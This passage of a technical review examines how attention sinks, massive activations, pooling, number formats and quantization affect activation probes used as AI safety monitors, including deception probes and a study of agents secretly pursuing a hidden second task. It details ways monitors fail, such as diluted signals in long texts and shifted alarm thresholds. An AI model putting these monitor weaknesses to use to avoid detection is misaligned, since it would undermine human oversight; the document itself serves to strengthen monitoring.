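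A study of gates needs similar controls, since gates add parameters and usually lower the loss. It should also include a model with sandwich normalization, which keeps its sinks but has much smaller activations, to show whether removing the sinks or shrinking the activations matters. The study would need several training runs of each type of model, which the published Qwen pair doesn't provide.

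## Whether probes become easier to train and more stable

Gated attention made probes much easier to train in what appears to be the only direct comparison on matched language models, but a routine preprocessing step helped nearly as much. Kim and colleagues used the Qwen team's matched pair of gated and ungated one-billion-parameter models. They trained a linear probe on each layer's activations to predict the next token in Wikipedia texts.

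After one pass through the training data, the ungated model's probes were much worse than the gated model's in layers 8 to 28, where massive activations emerge. Their loss was higher than a uniform guess would get by giving every token the same probability. The largest activation was 17,536 in the ungated model and 378 in the gated one.

Standardizing the activations, by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, removed most of the gap with the same amount of training. A smaller gap remained in layers 8 to 17, but leaving out the first token removed it. With five passes and a lower learning rate, the two models reached similar loss at all depths, with or without the first token.

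### Why large values make training difficult

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose each training step changes every weight by about 0.001, as a common optimizer might at the learning rate used here. For an activation of 0.2, this changes the probe's score by 0.0002. For an activation of 17,536, it changes the score by about 17.5, enough for the probe to give a wrong answer a probability close to 1. A learning rate small enough to prevent this would train the weights for the other dimensions far too slowly.

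Standardizing puts the dimensions on a similar scale without changing what a linear probe can express. If dimension k has mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ, then

Σₖ wₖ(xₖ − μₖ)/σₖ + b = Σₖ (wₖ/σₖ)xₖ + (b − Σₖ wₖμₖ/σₖ)

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations, so the ungated model's activations already contained the information. Probe training had failed to find a way to extract it.

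Including the first token when standardizing probably caused the small gap that remained. If the first of 128 tokens has a value of 17,536 in some dimension and the others are near zero, the standard deviation is about 1,544. After standardizing, the first token still has a value of about 11, while a difference of 1 between two ordinary tokens shrinks to 0.0006. Excluding the first token from the mean and standard deviation avoids this.

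Scaling also matters when researchers penalize large weights to prevent overfitting. A dimension with values 1,000 times larger needs a weight only 1/1,000 as large for the same effect, so a penalty on squared weights barely affects that weight. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) standardizes activations for this reason and saves the means and standard deviations with each probe to apply the same scaling to new data.

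A linear probe can also look weak because it was poorly trained. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared probes on 12 classification datasets using Google's Gemma 2 9B. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their linear probe had a median of 0.81, while logistic regression, also a linear classifier, had reached 0.94 in earlier work. They blame training settings that they had tuned for much larger probes. Linear probes can also converge slowly on vision models. On Fesser and colleagues' standard model, a linear probe's overlap score for labelling image regions rose from 0.49 after 25 epochs to 0.60 after 100.

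### What this means for the three views

Probes on the gated model train in fewer steps and depend less on scaling, but end up no more accurate, as one would expect if sinks are artefacts. This result supports correcting the tools at least as much as it supports removing sinks, because standardizing the probe's inputs takes little compute and works on models already in use.

This result gives little support to the idea that massive activations make useful information easier to read. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggested that compression in the middle layers helps concentrate features. If so, the ungated model's probes might have done better after enough training, but they didn't. The result is still compatible with the view that sinks serve a necessary function, because the gate may serve that function in the gated model.

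The probe in this comparison predicts the next token, which is not a safety task. It chooses among a whole vocabulary, and both models were trained to make this prediction, so both must contain the information it needs. A deception probe usually has only two classes, and the models may differ in how clearly they represent deception. The comparison also covers only one small model of each kind.

Many researchers who build safety probes already standardize activations. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that most earlier probing work used raw activations. But *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces a well-known deception probe with normalized activations, and the two large studies of probe stability discussed below also standardize them. For probes trained this way, a gate would probably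 make training only slightly easier.

A gate also doesn't guarantee that a probe will train easily. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect falsehoods on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, whose family has output gates. With one pass through about 153,000 examples, the linear probes' loss was 0.620 at the lowest of four learning rates and 0.339 at the highest, compared with 0.693 for guessing. The loss was still falling at the highest rate, so even that probe could probably have improved. This model has no ungated version for comparison, so we can't tell whether the gate helped.

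### Where a sink can enter a monitor

A monitor has to turn the activations at many tokens into one score, a step called pooling. The sink matters only if pooling includes the sink token.

Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and the first is a sink with an activation of 2,600 in one dimension. A probe with a weight of 0.01 in that dimension gives the sink a score of 26. Each harmless token scores −1 and each harmful token scores 4, and the harmful text contains five harmful tokens. Attention pooling averages these scores using softmax weights that the probe computes. The softmax inputs are 0 for harmless tokens, 3 for harmful tokens and 10 for the sink.

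| Pooling | Harmless text, sink skipped | Harmful text, sink skipped | Harmless text, sink included | Harmful text, sink included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.00 | −0.75 | −0.73 | −0.48 |
| Maximum | −1.0 | 4.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Attention | −1.0 | 1.6 | 25.9 | 25.8 |

With mean pooling, including the sink raises the score by 0.27, slightly more than the five harmful tokens do, so a threshold chosen without the sink would flag the harmless text. With maximum or attention pooling, the harmful tokens have almost no effect on the score when the sink is included.

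A probe trained with the sink included can largely avoid these problems. The sink's vector is nearly the same in every text, so training can reduce the probe's weight on the sink's dimension or offset the sink's contribution with a constant. A constant works less well for mean pooling when texts vary in length, because the sink's contribution shrinks as the text grows. In the example, it would fall from 0.27 at 100 tokens to 0.0027 at 10,000. The risk is greater when developers train the probe on ordinary tokens and then run it on the whole text, including the sink.

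Many monitors never read the first token. Hollinsworth and colleagues read either the last token or the tokens of the final user and assistant turns. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) pools only over a chosen set of tokens, which it calls a detection mask.

Skipping the first token may not be enough, since massive activations can also occur at full stops and line breaks. Of the strong sinks Kim and colleagues found after the first token, 43% to 45% were at delimiters such as full stops, commas and line breaks.

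Another option is to scale each token's vector to length one before probing. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), probes on scaled vectors were almost as accurate as probes on the originals, while probes given only the length did little better than chance. The paper also found that vector lengths vary widely when early sink tokens are pooled with later ones. Scaling keeps a sink from dominating because of its length, but an average still includes the sink's direction.

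### How the Gemini probes pool

The probes that Kramár and colleagues developed for Google's Gemini show a more serious pooling problem, which has little to do with sinks. The probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Training on texts of up to a million tokens is expensive, so the team trained most of them on short texts and tested them on very long ones. The harmless long texts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

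Most of the probes first pass each token's activations through a small neural network. An attention probe with several heads then computes

Σₕ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)

where yⱼ is the network's output for token j, and qₕ and vₕ are trained vectors for head h. MultiMax, one of the team's new designs, instead takes the highest vₕ·yⱼ in the text for each head and adds up the results. The design they selected for further tests computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and takes the maximum over all windows.

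| Pooling | Attacks missed in long texts | False alarms on harmless long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of a moving average of linear scores | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum over ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long texts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Mean pooling fails because it dilutes the signal. With the scores from the earlier example, a harmful request of 1,000 tokens would raise the mean of a 900,000-token text by less than 0.006. A sink would raise it by only 0.00003, so removing the sink would not help. Attention pooling weakens similarly, because hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens can together take most of the weight, even if each gets very little.

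Training on long texts also solves the problem, but it required 22 times the resources. Taking a maximum requires fewer resources, although it makes the monitor more sensitive to any single extreme token. A sink-free model could make such a monitor somewhat safer to use on whole texts, but developers can get the same protection by skipping the sink or including it in the training data.

### Changes in batch size and number format

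A monitor should also give the same verdict when the developer changes how the model runs. GPUs may add numbers in a different order depending on how many texts they process together (the batch size), which changes the rounding. Rounding also depends on the number format. Float16 and bfloat16 both use 16 bits, but float16 is more precise and covers a much smaller range.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested 768 probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, none of which has a gate or a sink logit. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri trained each probe under one configuration and tested it under the others, using three batch sizes and three number formats.

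For probes that read the last token of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of verdicts changed. Probes on standard models are therefore already very stable when the text stays the same.

Verdicts changed more often when the probes read text that the model had generated. At the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between runs. The rate was 0.15% where the recorded tokens matched and 12.9% where the text had diverged. Rounding can change which token the model ranks highest, which then changes the text that follows. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 gave 25% of texts a different token at position 20.

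A sink-free model would have the same problem whenever two tokens are almost equally likely. Developers can instead use software that gives identical results for every batch size, or run the finished text through the model again before probing it. In 32-bit precision, changing the batch size altered none of the generated tokens Khatri compared and none of 201,960 verdicts.

Massive activations do little harm here because these formats are floating-point, so the rounding step depends on each number's size. In bfloat16, neighbouring values are 128 apart near 17,536 but only about 0.001 apart near 0.2. A massive activation is rounded coarsely, but it doesn't make the rounding coarser in other dimensions. Consistent with this, Khatri found almost no relationship between a vector's length and its relative rounding error.

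Both tasks are simple, and the batches contained at most 16 texts. Khatri expects safety monitors to be more sensitive, because they often have to keep false alarms very rare on harder cases, where more scores lie close to the threshold. Probes on quantized models need separate tests.

### When activations exceed the format's range

Large activations did cause one complete failure. Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number float16 can represent. Every activation vector at three of the four depths Khatri recorded became invalid, as did all of the model's output scores, so Khatri had to exclude this configuration from the results.

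Smaller activations would prevent the failure, but removing sinks might not. Developers who investigated it attributed it to the scaling of Gemma's token embeddings together with large weights after normalization, not to attention. A sink logit doesn't guarantee small activations either. Chen and colleagues measured a value of 43,008 in gpt-oss-20b, about two thirds of the float16 limit.

Running the model in bfloat16, which has roughly the same range as 32-bit numbers, fixes the problem. The failure is also easy to notice because the model itself stops working, which makes it less dangerous than a monitor that keeps running but gives slightly wrong scores.

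### How much instability is left to remove

How well a deception probe works seems to depend mostly on the instructions researchers give the model when training the probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes on standardized activations from Gemma 2 9B. Each learned to distinguish a model told to be honest from one told to be deceptive. The wording of these instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The choice of layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts in the training data 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. Results for Llama 3.3 70B were similar.

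All the chosen tokens were in the model's response, so the study doesn't show what happens when a probe reads a sink at the start of the text. Changing the training instructions from the usual ones to ones about lying under pressure raised AUROC from 0.37 to 0.70 on one set of lies about known facts.

Results also vary among models with gates. Hollinsworth and colleagues monitored AI agents, some of which were secretly pursuing a second task, by adding a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and reading the activations at a fixed answer. Changing the question shifted AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen3.5 model, but by at most 0.06 on the models with 9 billion parameters or more. In Kimi K3, which also has gates, linear probes reached 0.89 and probes that combined many tokens and layers reached 0.98.

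A sink-free design can therefore add little stability to a monitor that already standardizes its inputs, skips the sink token and runs in a suitable number format. It could still help developers who omit one of these steps, because the omission would do less harm. A direct test would be to train deception probes on the two Qwen models that Kim and colleagues used, with the same instructions and tokens, and compare the probes' false alarms at a fixed threshold.

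## Monitoring a quantized model

Developers often quantize a model before deploying it, to save memory and computing time. A monitor trained on the full-precision model then reads slightly different activations. Massive activations make the quantization grid coarse, which distorts the other activations and can make the monitor fail. One argument for sink-free designs is therefore that removing massive activations should protect the monitor.

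The evidence for these steps is uneven. Massive activations make the simplest quantization grids coarser, but common quantization methods avoid most of the damage. Rounding changes a model's internal features even when activations aren't used to set the grid. Probes trained at full precision have mostly kept working after quantization, at least by a measure that doesn't depend on the alarm threshold.

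### How one large value coarsens the grid

An 8-bit grid that is symmetric around zero has 127 steps on each side. The simplest method uses one scale for a whole tensor, such as the activations of all tokens in a layer, so the largest value sets the step size:

step = max|x| / 127

In the Qwen ablation, the largest activation, averaged over layers, was 1,053 without a gate and 94 with the best gate. These maxima give quantization steps of about 8.3 and 0.74. An ordinary activation of 2 rounds to 0 with the larger step, because it is less than half a step, and to 2.2 (three steps) with the smaller one.

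A 4-bit grid has only seven steps on each side of zero, so even a maximum activation of 94 gives steps of 13.4, and an activation of 2 rounds to zero with or without the gate. gpt-oss-20b has a sink logit, but its largest activation is still 43,008, which would give 8-bit steps of about 339.

These examples assume that the developer rounds the residual stream itself. Most methods instead round the inputs to matrix multiplications, many of which have just passed through normalization. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, normalization limits the magnitude of every entry to 64, the square root of the dimension, before the model applies its trained weights. An 8-bit step is then at most about 0.5, so an ordinary entry near 1 does not round to zero. Massive activations should therefore do the most harm when a method also rounds what each layer writes to the stream.

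### Finer scales and rotations

Developers can also keep the massive activations and change the quantization grid. Giving each token its own scale confines the effect of a massive activation to that token, but doesn't help with outlier features.

Block scales help with both. If each block of 32 neighbouring dimensions has its own scale, two outlier dimensions can make quantization coarser for at most 64 of a token's 4,096 values, or 1.6%.

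A rotation spreads an outlier over all dimensions. The developer multiplies the activations x by an orthogonal matrix Q and adjusts the weights W to compensate:

(WQᵀ)(Qx) = Wx

The layer's output stays the same, but the quantizer now acts on Qx. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) work out the ideal case, in which the rotation turns one value of size α into D values of size α/√D. With α = 1,053 and D = 4,096, each value is about 16.5, and the 8-bit step shrinks from 8.3 to 0.13. This is finer than the gated model's step without a rotation, which is 0.74. Real rotations spread the value less evenly, so the gain is somewhat smaller.

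Other methods keep the outlier dimensions in 16 bits or shift part of their range from the activations into the weights. Many popular 4-bit formats round only the weights, so large activations can't make the rounding coarser. Large activations can still increase the error in the layer's output, because the layer multiplies each weight's rounding error by its input activation.

### Low-bit results for sink-free models

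The strongest low-bit results date from 2023 and 2024 and used simple quantization. Bondarenko and colleagues' clipped softmax kept an 8-bit BERT usable when the standard version failed. Kaul and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style and Llama-style models with softmax-plus-one and their own optimizer, OrthoAdam, in place of the usual Adam.

Adam adjusts the size of each weight's update separately, using that weight's past gradients. Kaul and colleagues argue that this lets particular dimensions grow very large during training. OrthoAdam rotates the gradients, computes Adam's update in the rotated coordinates and rotates the update back.

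The table shows how much each type of quantization raised perplexity. At full precision, the two changes made almost no difference.

| Quantization | GPT-2 style, 1.4 billion parameters, standard | With both changes | Llama style, 130 million parameters, standard | With both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, one scale per tensor, layer inputs and outputs | 31.6 | 0.12 | 26.2 | 3.5 |
| 8-bit, one scale per tensor, layer inputs only | 1.75 | 0.10 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
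| 8-bit, one scale per channel, layer inputs only | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 4-bit, weights only | 3,564 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

All three 8-bit methods also round the weights. Most of the 8-bit damage came from rounding the layers' outputs, as expected if normalization protects many of the inputs. Without output rounding, finer scales alone cut the larger standard model's penalty from 1.75 to 0.24, and retraining with both changes cut it to 0.10.

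The two standard models responded very differently to 4-bit weights. Kaul and colleagues found that in the models with outlier activations, the largest weights act on the same dimensions as the outliers. Large weights make the quantization grid coarser, which may explain part of the GPT-2-style model's failure.

The results don't show that softmax-plus-one alone protects a quantized model, because Kaul and colleagues report low-bit results only for both changes together. In a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters, they did measure the effect of each change on activations:

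| Training | First token receives the most attention | Largest activation at first token | Largest activation at other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.7% | 7,018 | 1,015 |
| Softmax-plus-one | 2.4% | 1,134 | 968 |
| OrthoAdam | 42.4% | 4,285 | 433 |
| Both | 1.9% | 318 | 262 |

The first column of figures is the share of head-position pairs in which the first token received more attention than any other. The activations are averages over layers. Softmax-plus-one nearly eliminated the sink and cut the first token's largest activation by a factor of six, but barely changed the outliers at other tokens. Those outliers fell substantially only with OrthoAdam. Here, removing sinks clearly did not remove outlier features, which per-token scales can't handle.

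More recently, Zuhri and colleagues quantized their softpick and softmax models to 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits with three widely used methods. At 340 million parameters, the quantized softpick models scored consistently better than the quantized softmax models on language benchmarks, and their advantage grew as precision fell.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the softpick model already performed worse than the softmax model before quantization, and the gap narrowed at lower precision. The narrowing is weaker evidence of robustness, because two models can also score alike when quantization has badly damaged both. These tests measure the quantized model's performance, which may not match how well a monitor works on it.

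### What rounding does to internal features

A quantized model can predict text well even when its internal features have changed. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tested this on Gemma-2-2B with a public SAE for layer 12. Duan rounded the model's weights, left the SAE unchanged, and ran both versions of the model on the same 500,000 tokens. Duan included only features active on more than 0.1% of tokens, and counted a feature as surviving if its activations in the quantized and full-precision models had a correlation above 0.9.

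Duan measured perplexity in two ways. One cut the text into separate blocks of 256 tokens, and the other used overlapping windows of 2,048.

| Weight precision | Features that survived | Features with correlation below 0.5 | Perplexity change, separate blocks | Perplexity change, overlapping windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 99.1% | 0% | +2.62% | +0.82% |
| 7 bits | 81.3% | 0% | −5.65% | −6.49% |
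| 6 bits | 51.3% | 0% | +3.99% | −3.45% |
| 5 bits | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.72% | – |
| 4 bits | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.08% | – |

At 6 bits, perplexity measured with overlapping windows improved, but only 51.3% of features survived. The other 48.7% were blurred, but none were lost, because none had a correlation below 0.5. A monitor that relies on a blurred feature may still detect most of what it did before, but a threshold chosen at full precision may no longer be appropriate.

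The improvement in perplexity may be less meaningful than it looks. At full precision, perplexity was 459 in separate blocks and 46 with overlapping windows, which is high for this model. One possible cause is that the text lacked a start marker, which Gemma models use as their sink. If the set-up already impaired the model, a small improvement after rounding is weak evidence about normal use. The loss of features is stronger evidence, because 8-bit rounding left almost all of them intact in the same set-up.

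Massive activations probably aren't the main cause of this damage. Duan rounded only weights, with a separate scale for each output channel, so activations didn't affect the rounding grid. A feature's highest activation was the best single predictor of whether it survived. At 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by this measure survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. This is probably because rounding adds noise, which affects weak signals more.

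Removing the smallest weights instead of rounding them damaged largely the same features. Duan removed enough weights to raise perplexity about as much as rounding did, and the correlation between the two rankings of damaged features was 0.98. A sink-free model would presumably have weak features too, so there is little reason to expect it to avoid this damage.

Quantization also changes which heads have the strongest sinks, though only moderately. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (Chen, Kuo and Ou, 2026) compared three small models before and after 4-bit weight quantization. It ranked all heads by their average attention to the first token over 500 texts of about 4,096 tokens. The rankings before and after quantization had correlations of at least 0.980.

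| Model | Top 10% of heads | Still in the top 10% after quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 34 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52 | 46 |

Heads near the cut-off can swap places after a tiny change, so the losses in the table look worse than they are. But some layers changed much more than others. In the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.033. Chen and colleagues couldn't explain why the late layers of the Qwen models changed most. The spread of a layer's weights didn't predict how much the layer changed.

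For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the type of text affected which heads were the top sink heads more than the precision did. At the same precision, the sets of top heads for web pages and long documents had an overlap of only 0.36 (shared heads divided by all heads in either set). Quantizing the model and testing it on the same documents gave an overlap of about 0.89. A monitor that depends on a fixed list of sink heads would therefore need checking on new kinds of text even if the developer never quantized the model. A probe that skips the first token doesn't use such a list.

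### Frozen probes after quantization

Quantization has done little harm to probes in direct tests. Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, then changed the models without retraining the probes. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts a model should refuse. Each probe took its input from the last token of the prompt at one of six layers.

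Duan compared quantization with two fine-tuning methods, LoRA and QLoRA. LoRA trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and QLoRA does the same on a model with 4-bit weights. In the table, a case is one probe tested after one change to the model, and a large drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05.

| Change to the model | Cases | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
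|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other 4-bit methods, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The row for 8-bit weights and activations is the most relevant to massive activations. Duan tested this method only on Qwen2.5-7B, the model in which Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held almost all the variance. If massive activations made probes fail after quantization, this model should have been among the most vulnerable, yet only one of 120 cases showed a large drop. The method, which resembles SmoothQuant, moves some of the outliers' range into the weights. The result therefore shows that a good quantizer can protect probes without changing the model's architecture, but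 it doesn't show how well probes would work with a cruder quantizer.

Several differences may explain why probes survive 4-bit weights when most of Gemma's SAE features did not. The two studies used different quantization methods and different tests. A feature had to keep nearly the same activation pattern over all tokens, while a probe only had to keep ranking harmful texts above harmless ones. A probe can also combine many dimensions that carry the same information, so errors in some of them may cancel.

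Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found a larger effect in one model. Their probes distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. They also tested a different kind of probe, which reads how a text relates to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. For each anchor, it receives the angle

s(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

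where u and v are the activations for the text and the anchor, joined together over six layers. The table shows the change in AUROC. The figures for standard probes are averages over the same six layers.

| Change to the model | Qwen2.5-3B, standard | Qwen2.5-3B, anchored | Qwen2.5-7B, standard | Qwen2.5-7B, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization | −0.036 | −0.003 | −0.002 | +0.001 |
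| 8-bit quantization | −0.023 | −0.003 | −0.003 | −0.001 |
| QLoRA fine-tuning on refusals | −0.093 | −0.042 | −0.048 | −0.001 |
| LoRA fine-tuning on refusals | −0.097 | −0.033 | −0.081 | −0.003 |

Quantization did far less harm than fine-tuning the model on refusals, but the loss in the 3-billion-parameter model was concentrated in one layer. If the other five layers had not changed, the probe at that layer would have lost about 0.22 after 4-bit quantization. A developer monitoring that layer could lose much of the monitor's value even though the average across layers looks acceptable.

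Anchored probes removed almost all of this loss, apparently because they combine layers. When they read one layer at a time, they lost 0.026 and 0.023, nearly as much as standard probes. Bakker and Louizos didn't measure whether the vulnerable layer had unusually large activations. A gate might have protected that layer, but combining layers also prevented most of the loss.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold does not

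AUROC can stay the same while false alarms increase. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking of texts, and therefore AUROC, unchanged, but it can push harmless texts over the alarm threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless texts follow a normal distribution and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, which gives a 1% false alarm rate. Raising all scores by 0.27 standard deviations doubles that rate, and raising them by 1.3 increases it to about 15%.

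Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found shifts of this size. In each of 18 comparisons, they froze a probe and its threshold and replaced the model with a later release or training stage. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of them. In the worst case, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058.

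In a comparison of two releases of Mistral's instruction-tuned model, the monitor instead missed more harmful prompts. The share it detected fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

None of these 18 updates was quantization, which usually changes a model much less. But Shire and Kim also applied the AUROC criteria from Duan's benchmark, and those criteria flagged none of the 18. The benchmark's good results for quantized models therefore don't rule out a threshold shift. Duan recorded how many harmful texts the probes caught at false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%, but combined the figures for quantization and fine-tuning.

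Compressing a model can move a probe's scores relative to the threshold for flagging a prompt. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which a frozen harm probe flagged fewer prompts after pruning removed two of every four weights. Quantization and pruning damaged similar features in Gemma, so quantization might also cause a probe to flag fewer prompts, but this is an inference.

Outliers could cause such a shift. A value that is nearly the same in every text gets nearly the same rounding error each time, so the error moves all scores in the same direction. For a probe that skips the sink, outlier features are the more likely cause because they also occur at ordinary tokens. This limits how much a sink-free design could help, since Qiu and colleagues still found outlier features in models with a sink logit or a gate.

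A developer can check for a threshold shift without new labels. Shire and Kim keep a set of harmless prompts and compare the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores before (0) and after (1) the update. With threshold T, and Q(z) as the share of a normal distribution above z, the estimated change in false alarms is

G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

A value of at least 2 or at most 0.5 raises a warning. In tests across many layers, this check caught 91.8% of the cases in which false alarms had doubled or halved, while the AUROC criteria caught 1.9%. The check cleared 89.8% of the other cases.

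The repair, choosing a new threshold on the stored harmless prompts, is also simple. In the nine comparisons where the researchers tested it, it brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. However, the stored prompts need protection, because replacing 1% of them with high-scoring harmful prompts raised the new threshold so much that the monitor caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

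Repairing the activations worked less well than adjusting the threshold. Duan had fitted a map from the updated model's activations back to the original ones and restored AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair. Shire and Kim tested two such maps. A ridge regression map kept AUROC high, but the false alarm rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in every comparison. A map restricted to rotations did better but still missed the target in 6 of the 9 comparisons in their first set.

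### The missing test

None of these studies tested a monitor on a quantized sink-free model. Bakker and Louizos ran probes on gpt-oss-20b, which has sink logits, but they compared quantized and full-precision versions only for two Qwen2.5 models.

The Qwen team's matched pair of one-billion-parameter models would make a first test inexpensive. Their largest activations, 17,536 without a gate and 378 with one, would give 8-bit steps of about 138 and 3 if a single scale covered the residual stream. The experiment could proceed as follows:

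1. Train the same safety probes on both models at full precision. Standardize the activations, leave out the first token, and choose each threshold so that 1% of harmless texts raise an alarm. Then freeze the probes and thresholds.
2. Quantize both models in the same way. Test 8-bit and 4-bit activations with one scale per tensor, one per token and one per block, and with a rotation. Add a condition that rounds only the weights.
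3. Run each model's full-precision and quantized versions on identical, finished texts. Otherwise the two versions might generate different text, which Khatri found to be the main reason verdicts changed.

The researchers should report the false-alarm rate, the detection rate and how many verdicts flip. Suppose the monitor flags 100 of 10,000 harmless texts before rounding, and rounding pulls 50 of those below the threshold and pushes 50 others above it. The false-alarm rate stays at 1%, but half of the flagged texts are different. The test also needs many harmless texts. At a 1% rate, 10,000 texts produce about 100 false alarms, with a standard error of 10. A sample of 1,000 produces about 10, with a standard error of about 3, so even a doubling would be hard to distinguish from chance.

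If the gated model's monitor were more stable only when each tensor had a single scale, a better quantizer would fix the problem without a new architecture. An advantage that remained with block scales and rotations would be much stronger evidence for sink-free designs. If the advantage also appeared when only the weights were rounded, a finer activation grid could not be the whole explanation.

Like the circuit study proposed earlier, a larger study should add a model with sandwich normalization and several training runs of each type of model. The repeated runs are needed because any single model could have a vulnerable layer like the one in Qwen2.5-3B by chance. The study should also include a gated model trained with OrthoAdam, which will probably have fewer outlier features.
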